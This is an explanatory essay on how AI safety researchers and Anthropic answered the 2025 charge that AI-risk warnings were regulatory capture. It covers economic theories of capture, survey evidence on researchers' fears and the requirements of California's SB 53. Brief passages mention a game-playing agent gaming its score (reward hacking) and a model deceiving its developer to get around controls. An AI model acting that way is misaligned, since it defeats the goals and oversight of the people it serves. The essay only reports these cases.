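# How AI safety researchers, nonprofits and lab staff answered the regulatory capture accusation of 2025

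## What the accusation claimed and what would prove it

In 2025 officials in the Trump administration and several venture investors argued that warnings of AI catastrophe were a commercial strategy. They said the companies and advocates who warned of disaster wanted rules that large AI developers could afford and smaller rivals could not. David Sacks made the best-known version of the accusation on October 14, when he wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In the same post, he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

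Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Gizmodo noted that he was a special government employee, a temporary status for outside advisers. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, often speak about severe risks from AI. Sacks was answering an essay Clark had published the day before.

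Anthropic and the White House were already at odds. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that Amodei had urged the White House to drop a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. Amodei had also missed a White House dinner for technology executives in September, and Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. These disputes don't establish whether the charge was true, but they help explain why Sacks singled out one company when several others had also asked for AI rules.

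### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Economists usually trace the idea to 1971, when George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The article has become the standard citation for regulatory capture, though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

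Stigler argued that a government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, hindering substitute products or fixing prices. Subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money, so an industry with political power will usually prefer that the government keep competitors out. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since it was created in 1938.

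Another of his cases shows how capture can appear in the text of a rule. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations. Trucks that served only one station, and so did not compete with the railroad, could carry 14,000 pounds. The two limits make sense as protection for the railroads but not as a way to reduce wear on the roads.

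Stigler also observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, which fits the 2025 accusation less well. When the federal government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 percent. A rule that an industry helped to write may therefore favor its small firms, and nobody can know which firms it favors without reading it.

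The weakness of this approach lies in how it infers motive. Stigler held that the true purpose of a regulation should be deduced from its effects, so that whoever gains was probably behind it. But every rule makes somebody better off, and an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, built a stricter test in response. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone alleging it should do three things:

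1. Set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry, or part of it, intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss write that benefit to the industry is "deeply insufficient" on its own to prove capture, because it could come from coincidence, a regulator's mistake or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit some firms. They concede that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think people allege capture far too freely, often as a step towards demanding that a regulation be scrapped.

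Sacks's accusation changed over time in a way that affects what he would have to prove. By using the word "strategy" in the October post, he asserted that Anthropic was acting on purpose. By March 2026 he allowed that its motives might be ideological and not commercial. "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture," Sacks said on the All-In podcast, in remarks that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported approvingly. He argued that Anthropic's policies play "into the hands of the big companies" and leave new entrants facing barriers they cannot overcome. Stigler might have accepted that as capture, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it is a complaint about side effects, possibly a good one, and should not be called capture.

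The first item on their list causes the most trouble in the AI case. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means bending policy away from the law's intent. That works for an agency with a settled mandate, but it helps little when the dispute is over which statutes to pass. Whether an AI safety rule serves the public depends on the size of the catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control. A rule that burdens startups may still serve the public if that risk is substantial, but even a small burden is wasteful if the risk is negligible. Much of the argument about motives is a disagreement about the size of this risk, which no finding about Anthropic's lobbying can settle.

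Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse than it could be but the public still gains on balance, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new one. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. A weakly captured AI law needs amending, and only strong capture would justify setting such laws aside altogether, as the moratorium would have done.

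### Raising rivals' costs

The economic mechanism behind the accusation is called raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage through rules that cost competitors relatively more than oneself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Unlike predatory pricing, raising a competitor's costs doesn't require the large firm to lose money first, and the firm gains even if the competitor stays in business, because a competitor with higher costs produces less. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

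A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write safety plans and file reports, and that this costs $1 million a year whatever the size of the firm. The last column adds a size threshold, a level of revenue, spending or training compute below which a law, or part of it, does not apply. (Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.)

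| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, all firms covered | Cost as share of revenue, firms under $100 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 0% |
| $200 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the small firm gives up a share of its revenue a thousand times as large as the giant's. If both had been earning a 15 percent profit margin, the small firm's would fall to 5 percent and the giant's to 14.99 percent.

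In Salop and Scheffman's model, the giant profits from this law when it can raise its price by more than its own average cost rises. Here, with sales unchanged, any price increase above 0.01 percent would cover the giant's cost. But a fixed cost does not make each additional sale more expensive for the small firm, so it helps the giant mainly by driving small firms out or deterring new ones from starting. An accuser therefore needs evidence of one of these effects, which the percentage alone does not provide.

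With the threshold, the smallest firm pays nothing, which puts the giant at a slight disadvantage against it. The firm with $200 million in revenue is in the worst position, since it pays fifty times the giant's share. A law with a threshold could still protect the largest companies from mid-sized challengers, but anyone who says it protects them from startups has to explain how.

A burden on small firms does not prove capture. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose reassessment of Stigler appears in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), argues that rules which improve health or safety on balance can also have anticompetitive costs. His examples are federal drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which both weigh more heavily on small firms. Many small banks closed after Dodd-Frank.

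### Bootleggers and Baptists

Most people who campaign for AI safety rules do not own an AI company, so a theory in which firms buy regulation leaves them out. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described how such campaigners might fit in. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because a day without legal sales is good for business. The two groups need not meet or even like each other, but the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also profits the bootleggers.

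Yandle has since applied the theory to AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle suggests that Altman may be both Baptist and bootlegger. Yandle writes that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that a licensing system would also let OpenAI help set the standards for companies that came after it.

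This version of the charge is more generous than Sacks's and harder to answer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. It argues that their campaigns give cover to incumbents who want to raise their rivals' costs, and that consumers lose just as much as if the industry had lobbied alone. Proving the advocates' good faith does not rebut this argument. But the argument does require an actual bootlegger, a company that works to get a particular rule because it would profit from it. R Street says large AI firms would have a motive because model prices are falling and the market leader changes often. A motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the charge. Carpenter and Moss compare the situation to a murder in which neighbors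 heard the victim quarrel with his son, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him.

### From Andreessen's essay to Sacks's post

The accusation was at least two years old when Sacks made it. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) used the heading "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators," and predicted that the bootleggers would win and the result would be a cartel. Andreessen also argued that big AI companies should build as fast as they can but should not be allowed to achieve regulatory capture. At that time, soon after Altman's licensing proposal, the suspicion fell on the leading AI companies in general.

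Vice President JD Vance brought the argument into the new administration's policy on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). "When a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations," he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers" and said the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms.

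Vance named no AI company, and his advice amounts to a question worth asking any firm that seeks regulation. It only partly described the people in Paris that week. Altman, who ran the best-known AI company, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, according to the Associated Press account by Adamson and Madhani (2025), *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. Amodei did complain that the summit had neglected AI's risks, calling it a "missed opportunity."

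Eight months later, Sacks turned Vance's general question into an accusation against Anthropic. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within about a week, Amodei published a long statement against what he called "inaccurate claims", using Vance's words to defend Anthropic. Fortune (2025) covered the statement along with a defense by Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys." Hoffman disclosed that Greylock had invested in Anthropic.

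Investors therefore appeared on both sides, and most had money at stake. The accusers also drew on Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration planned to block AI startups and leave two or three companies under tight federal control. Sacks tied Anthropic to that claim by pointing out that it had hired former Biden officials. The quarrel continued after Sacks's time as czar ended. In August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that trusted contacts had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called the attitude "hubristic" and repeated the capture charge. Baker's account was secondhand, and Amodei responded to it on X.

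### Five claims in one charge

Sacks and his allies combined five claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. They said that the fear of AI is insincere, that the rules hurt startups, that Anthropic caused the wave of state bills, that hidden or concentrated money drives the advocacy, and that the real target is open models.

Insincerity is the hardest of these to test because most of the evidence is in people's heads. Internal messages in which executives dismissed the dangers they described in public would be close to decisive. So would a record of warnings that began only once a company had a lead to protect. It would be strong evidence of sincerity if the same people had issued the same warnings before they had anything to sell, if researchers with no stake in any AI company shared the fear, or if a company backed rules that cost it more than its competitors.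 But because a person can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it, proof of sincerity would refute the charge of "fear-mongering" without refuting the R Street version.

Whether the rules hurt startups can be tested by reading the laws and working out what compliance costs. The main test case is SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to be transparent about safety. For SB 53 or any other law, the accusers would need to show that it applies to small firms and costs them a meaningful share of revenue, or that startups have closed, moved or never launched because of it. A threshold high enough to exempt every startup would be strong evidence against the accusers, but not conclusive, since a developer above the threshold can pass its costs on to small firms that build on its models, and a startup may grow past the threshold. The accusers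 sometimes treat state AI laws as a single burden, which is a mistake here because a harsh bill in one state is not evidence that a mild one in another hurts startups.

To call Anthropic "principally responsible" is to claim that most of the state bills would not exist without it. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures over about a year, which is a lot for one company to have caused. Drafts written by Anthropic, lobbying records across many states, or sponsors who said they acted at its request would support Sacks. Bills on subjects Anthropic never lobbied on would count against him, as would bills introduced before it took a position or bills it tried to soften. State legislators may instead simply have been responding to voters. In a Pew poll that R Street cites, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25 percent rated its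 benefits as high.

Sacks added the claim about donors in November 2025, after the October post had not mentioned them. It makes two separate complaints, that the money is concentrated and that it is hidden. Much of the funding for AI safety work comes from Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), its largest philanthropic funder, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Much also comes from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Grant records and tax filings can show how large a share one donor provides and whether anyone concealed it. To prove capture, an accuser would also have to show that the donor stood to profit from the rules or that an AI company directed the money. Grantees who took positions against their funder's financial interests would be evidence against capture. The same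 records exist for the accusers' side, and the same questions apply.

The suspicion about open models has a sound economic basis. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so it competes directly with companies that charge for access. Stigler listed the suppression of substitutes among the things industries want from government, and gave the example of butter producers who wanted to get rid of margarine. In March 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which developers would need Washington's approval before releasing new models. Evidence that Anthropic or its allies had proposed this would support the claim. So would evidence that they had proposed a duty developers cannot meet once copies of a model are on other people's computers, such as an obligation to shut every copy down. The claim would be much weaker if the laws they backed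 put the same duties on open and closed developers and left open ones able to comply. The main thing to look for in the drafting is a distinction that, like the two truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana, protects an incumbent and has no safety reason behind it.

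## Replies about sincerity

Sacks posted his accusation as a comment on Jack Clark's essay, so the first replies were about whether Clark meant what he had written. Clark had given the essay as a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter, Import AI, on October 13, 2025.

### What Clark feared and what he asked for

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light. The child finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find "true creatures," by which he meant powerful systems whose behavior their makers cannot fully explain or predict. He added that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

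Part of Clark's worry came from Anthropic's own testing. The company had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the month before, and its published test results showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, which is behavior suggesting that a model can detect what it is and what situation it is in. Clark said his policy views didn't depend on whether this was real self-awareness or an imitation of a person, since nobody could fully explain it either way.

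Clark also feared that AI systems would pursue goals their makers had not intended. His example was a program that he and Dario Amodei wrote about in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The program had learned to play a boat-racing game, and its goal was a high score. Instead of finishing the race, it kept steering its boat back through the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way. Clark thinks developers face the same problem when they train a language model on a reward that only roughly tracks being helpful.

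Clark's other fear was about AI systems that help build their successors. In 2025, coding tools were already speeding up work at AI companies and writing some of the code for later models. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he couldn't rule out that a future system would form its own preferences about the design of the next one.

Clark's essay contains very little to lobby for, although critics said it served a lobbying strategy. He wanted people in AI to talk openly about their worries and to listen to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He urged the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. He did not propose licensing, a pause or limits on open models, and he did not endorse any bill.

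One passage gives Sacks's accusation some support. Clark predicted "some crisis" and wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things," which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit a disaster. Clark concluded that a transparency regime should exist before the crisis comes, which is sensible if you expect one. Still, he plainly thought stronger rules might follow, so his modest requests in October 2025 don't show what Anthropic would want later.

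### People who vouched for Clark

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of the early replies in *AI #138 Part 2* (2025). Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, asked whether Sacks had considered "that Jack is simply being sincere." An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounds "as batshit to normies" as Clark's did without believing it.

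Roon's opinion has some weight because he works at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and gains nothing by defending a rival's honesty. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is better than a character reference because it points out that a policy chief who wants to be useful in Washington makes his job harder by comparing his company's products to creatures in the dark. But Clark first made that comparison to a friendly audience at The Curve, where Mowshowitz, who attended, reported a universally positive reaction. An essay can embarrass a company among officials and still help it with recruits and donors who share its outlook.

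Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, reached the same verdict in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Citing his long experience of "weighing corporate BS," he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." He did not share their outlook. He expected AI to keep making basic mistakes and to need human supervision for most tasks for the foreseeable future, and he described the quarrel as a real philosophical divide about the technology.

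All of these people were judging from the outside. Better evidence came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He also said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear elsewhere. If the warnings were a sales pitch, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private. The post is one person's account, not a set of internal documents, but Coxon was criticizing these companies at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter them.

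### Would a clever strategy anger the White House?

Other defenders pointed to Anthropic's conduct. Mowshowitz called it "utterly laughable" that the company would pursue regulatory capture in direct opposition to the White House's own AI czar, and TechCrunch made a similar point. To capture federal regulation, a company needs the goodwill of the officials who shape it, and Sacks was one of them in October 2025. A company looking for favors would have praised the administration's policy, but Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium, which the administration's technology advisers wanted.

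This argument seriously weakens the claim that Anthropic's strategy was "sophisticated," but it has two gaps. California did not need the White House's permission to pass SB 53, so a company that expected nothing from the federal government could have sought helpful rules from the state. Companies also often misjudge politics, and Mowshowitz himself thought Anthropic had at times badly handled the trade-off between improving policy and keeping the White House happy. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration make a federal capture strategy less likely, but they fit a clumsy strategy, or one aimed at the states, almost as well as they fit no strategy at all.

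### Warnings that came before the companies

A year after Sacks's post, the blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest later case for sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). By then AI companies were issuing starker warnings, and some were calling for a coordinated slowdown. Alexander rejected three theories about why as "clearly false": that the companies were advertising how powerful their products were, distracting from present-day harms, or seeking regulatory capture. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb."

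Alexander's main evidence for the claim about timing is Amodei's history. On October 27, 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of machines smarter than people. The record of the discussion is 62 pages long. According to Alexander, Amodei was already talking about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At the time, OpenAI did not exist, Anthropic would not be founded for more than seven years, and Amodei did not work in technology.

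Alexander follows the same concern through Amodei's years at OpenAI. In a July 2017 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Amodei said he worked mainly on safety, on what was then a two-person team with Paul Christiano. He worried that competing developers would let safety slip, and hoped they could cooperate. Alexander also cites a New Yorker report that Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, that year to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley outlined a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

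The 2013 discussion is the best single piece of evidence on sincerity because it took place before anyone had thought of founding Anthropic. It rules out the simplest version of the accusation, that Anthropic's leaders made up the danger once they had a market position to defend. It can't show that the belief has stayed unchanged, or that nobody at Anthropic has since noticed how convenient it might be. Amodei's record also isn't evidence of the sincerity of leaders who joined the warnings later.

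An economist might well call the 2017 plan for a coalition of leading AI developers, backed by an international authority, a cartel. Hedley and Amodei seem to have wanted it because they feared an arms race, and the complaint from inside the company was that it would not help OpenAI win. The coalition could still have shut out newcomers.

### What researchers outside the companies believe

Alexander names several prominent people who warn of catastrophe but have no company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10 and 50 percent. Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun says he is not worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company.

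Alexander also lists people who gave something up. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Christiano has since become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

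A list of names can't show how common a view is, because either side can assemble one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best source for that. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The invitation offered $50 for taking part. It described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people who already worried about AI.

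The team used four questions to ask about extinction. Everyone estimated how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
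|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In an appendix, Grace and colleagues compared respondents in academia with those in industry and found the same median estimate, 5 percent, for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. If commercial interests were behind the fear of AI, people at companies should have reported more of it than professors did, at least if they repeated the company line in an anonymous survey. The survey also took place two years before Sacks's post, so respondents weren't taking sides in that dispute.

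Alexander's figures come from a later, 2024 round of the survey, which had 1,580 respondents. He reports that over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72 percent wanted AI safety research prioritized more. The 2023 results were similar but slightly weaker. A majority gave 10 percent or more on only one of the four questions, and 70 percent wanted safety research prioritized more.

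The survey has drawn criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One possible complaint is that none of the three extinction questions was put to the whole sample. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who finished it answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that all four versions gave similar results.

Low participation is a more serious problem, since worried people might be keener to answer. Grace and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People in industry were underrepresented, which is almost an advantage here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 percent to a similar question, from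 an audience that had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. The wording and the year also differed, but people who were already convinced would probably not have produced the median of 5 percent that Grace and colleagues found.

The numbers are less reliable as estimates of the actual danger. The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first outcome is included in the second and so cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues say that wording effects are a reason to doubt how accurate such forecasts are. They also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave a median of 0.38 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent.

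In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. However, 55 percent said people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, which makes it harder to cite the survey in support of public alarm. Thirty-five percent said slower progress would make them more optimistic, and 39 percent said faster progress would. Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, although some of the difference could come from the questions or from who replied.

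Two funders of the 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are major donors to AI safety work, and the acknowledgments list Alexander under his legal name, Scott Siskind. So the survey is independent of the AI companies but not of the safety movement. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized data, so skeptics can check the results. The funding is a reason to check them, but it doesn't explain why professors and industry researchers gave the same answer.

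### "Then shut down"

Keith Rabois, a venture capitalist, replied that Anthropic would shut down if it truly believed its warnings.

The rejoinder assumes that closing the company would reduce the danger. It is appealing because most people would stop making a product they thought might kill everyone. But suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if her company stays in the race, and at 22 percent if it leaves, because less careful rivals would take its place. She would then have a reason to stay even if both figures terrified her. If the second figure were 18 percent, she ought to close the company, because the decision depends on the difference between the two risks rather than their size.

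Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI more than Anthropic does, accepted in a debate described by Albergotti that the company's employees are genuinely concerned, but called its mission hypocritical. He argued that by building AI while describing its safety as a problem to be worked on, Anthropic "makes it okay for anybody to build AI." His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but said it would be better if nobody were heading towards superintelligence.

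Shapira's charge is more damaging than Rabois's and is the opposite of Sacks's. Shapira thinks people at Anthropic are frightened but don't act accordingly. Coxon's resignation fits this view. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reported his warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its race. But Coxon also said that the people still building AI believe in the danger, so staying at an AI company is poor evidence that someone doesn't.

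Anthropic's choice to keep building may be evidence of motivated reasoning. Anyone who holds valuable shares in an AI company has a strong incentive to find the 22 percent estimate convincing. People reason this way without lying, and nobody outside the company can check the founder's two numbers. Rabois was right that the choice deserves suspicion, but it casts more doubt on the company's judgment than on its belief in the danger.

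### Why a sincere company can still back a bad rule

None of these replies can answer the software developer Jeffrey Emanuel's objection that Anthropic's motive does not change the effect of its actions. Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists makes the same point.

If "fear-mongering" means spreading a fear that one doesn't hold, the 2013 discussion, the survey and Coxon's account together make the charge very hard to believe about Clark and Amodei. Their sincerity also makes it harder to show the intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires, though it doesn't rule out mixed motives.

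A sincere advocate is in one respect more dangerous to startups than a cynic. The cynic wants only enough regulation to keep rivals out, and will resist anything that seriously hurts their own company. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction might accept the loss of a great many startups to reduce it, and might be right to do so if the estimate is correct.

A company's choice between rules would be better evidence of whether it seeks regulatory capture than its feelings about AI. If two versions of a law would reduce the danger equally and a company backs the one that is harder on its smaller competitors, fear of AI can't explain the choice. A request that lawmakers exempt those competitors would be hard to explain as capture.

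## Replies about startups and size thresholds

Anthropic's leaders say that months before Sacks's post, they asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies. Clark raised this in a thread replying to Sacks on X, which *AI #138 Part 2* reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers and that its coding models were helping thousands of entrepreneurs build companies. He said working with startups had taught Anthropic that "simple regulations would benefit the entire ecosystem," especially with a threshold to protect startups. He compared transparency about AI to the labels on food and medicine, and called SB 53 "lightweight." He also said good rules now would make a harsh reaction later less likely, and gave the nuclear industry as an example of what to avoid.

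Clark didn't explain how transparency rules would help a startup, but the comparison with labels suggests that published test results could save it some work. A small company choosing a model to build on can't test the model for every danger. Under SB 53 the benefit is probably modest, because the required reports deal mainly with catastrophic risk and most buyers care more about price and reliability.

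A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M" and therefore applied only to the very largest AI companies. He added that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He also argued that damaging startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

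The commercial argument applies only to startups that build products on Claude, since Anthropic earns money when they grow. Startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and a rule that drove them out could leave companies building on AI models with fewer to choose from and Anthropic with more customers. Whether SB 53 protects new model developers depends on its text.

### What SB 53 requires, and from whom

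SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

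The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. If a startup downloads somebody else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly, the adjusted model might count as a frontier model because of its original training. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, so the definition most naturally excludes the startup.

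An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small lab inside a giant corporation is therefore large under the law. A minority stake that gives a giant no control doesn't by itself make an independent lab large. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
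|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same duty |
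| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Make none about following its own framework either |
| Whistleblowers | Don't silence or punish staff who work on these risks for raising serious dangers, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
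| State penalties | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

The duties in the middle column are light. The basic facts include a website address and a way to contact the developer, and publishing them in a model card (a document describing a new model) meets the requirement. A critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A small lab would have to report this even if nobody was hurt.

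Most of the work comes from the framework. A large developer has to cover ten topics in it, including how it measures dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects its models from theft and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. It must then follow the framework, since it can be penalized for breaking its published commitments.

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large developers. A lab with $50 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to report one. Its employees can sue under the whistleblower rules, however. A court can award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins, and can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues.

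Amodei was therefore inaccurate in saying that SB 53 exempts "any company" below $500 million in revenue. The law exempts any company, whatever its revenue, that trains no model above 10^26 operations. Companies below $500 million that do train such a model have fewer duties than larger ones and face no state fines. The legislature seems to have intended this, since it wrote in its findings about avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier," which allows for duties on small companies that have reached it. When the law was about to take effect in January 2026, Anthropic described it more accurately, saying that it spared smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens."

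The error makes the law seem less demanding than it is, but it concerns the duties that cost least to meet and affects very few companies. It does little to help Sacks, who needed to show that rules like this one damage startups in general.

### Four hypothetical firms

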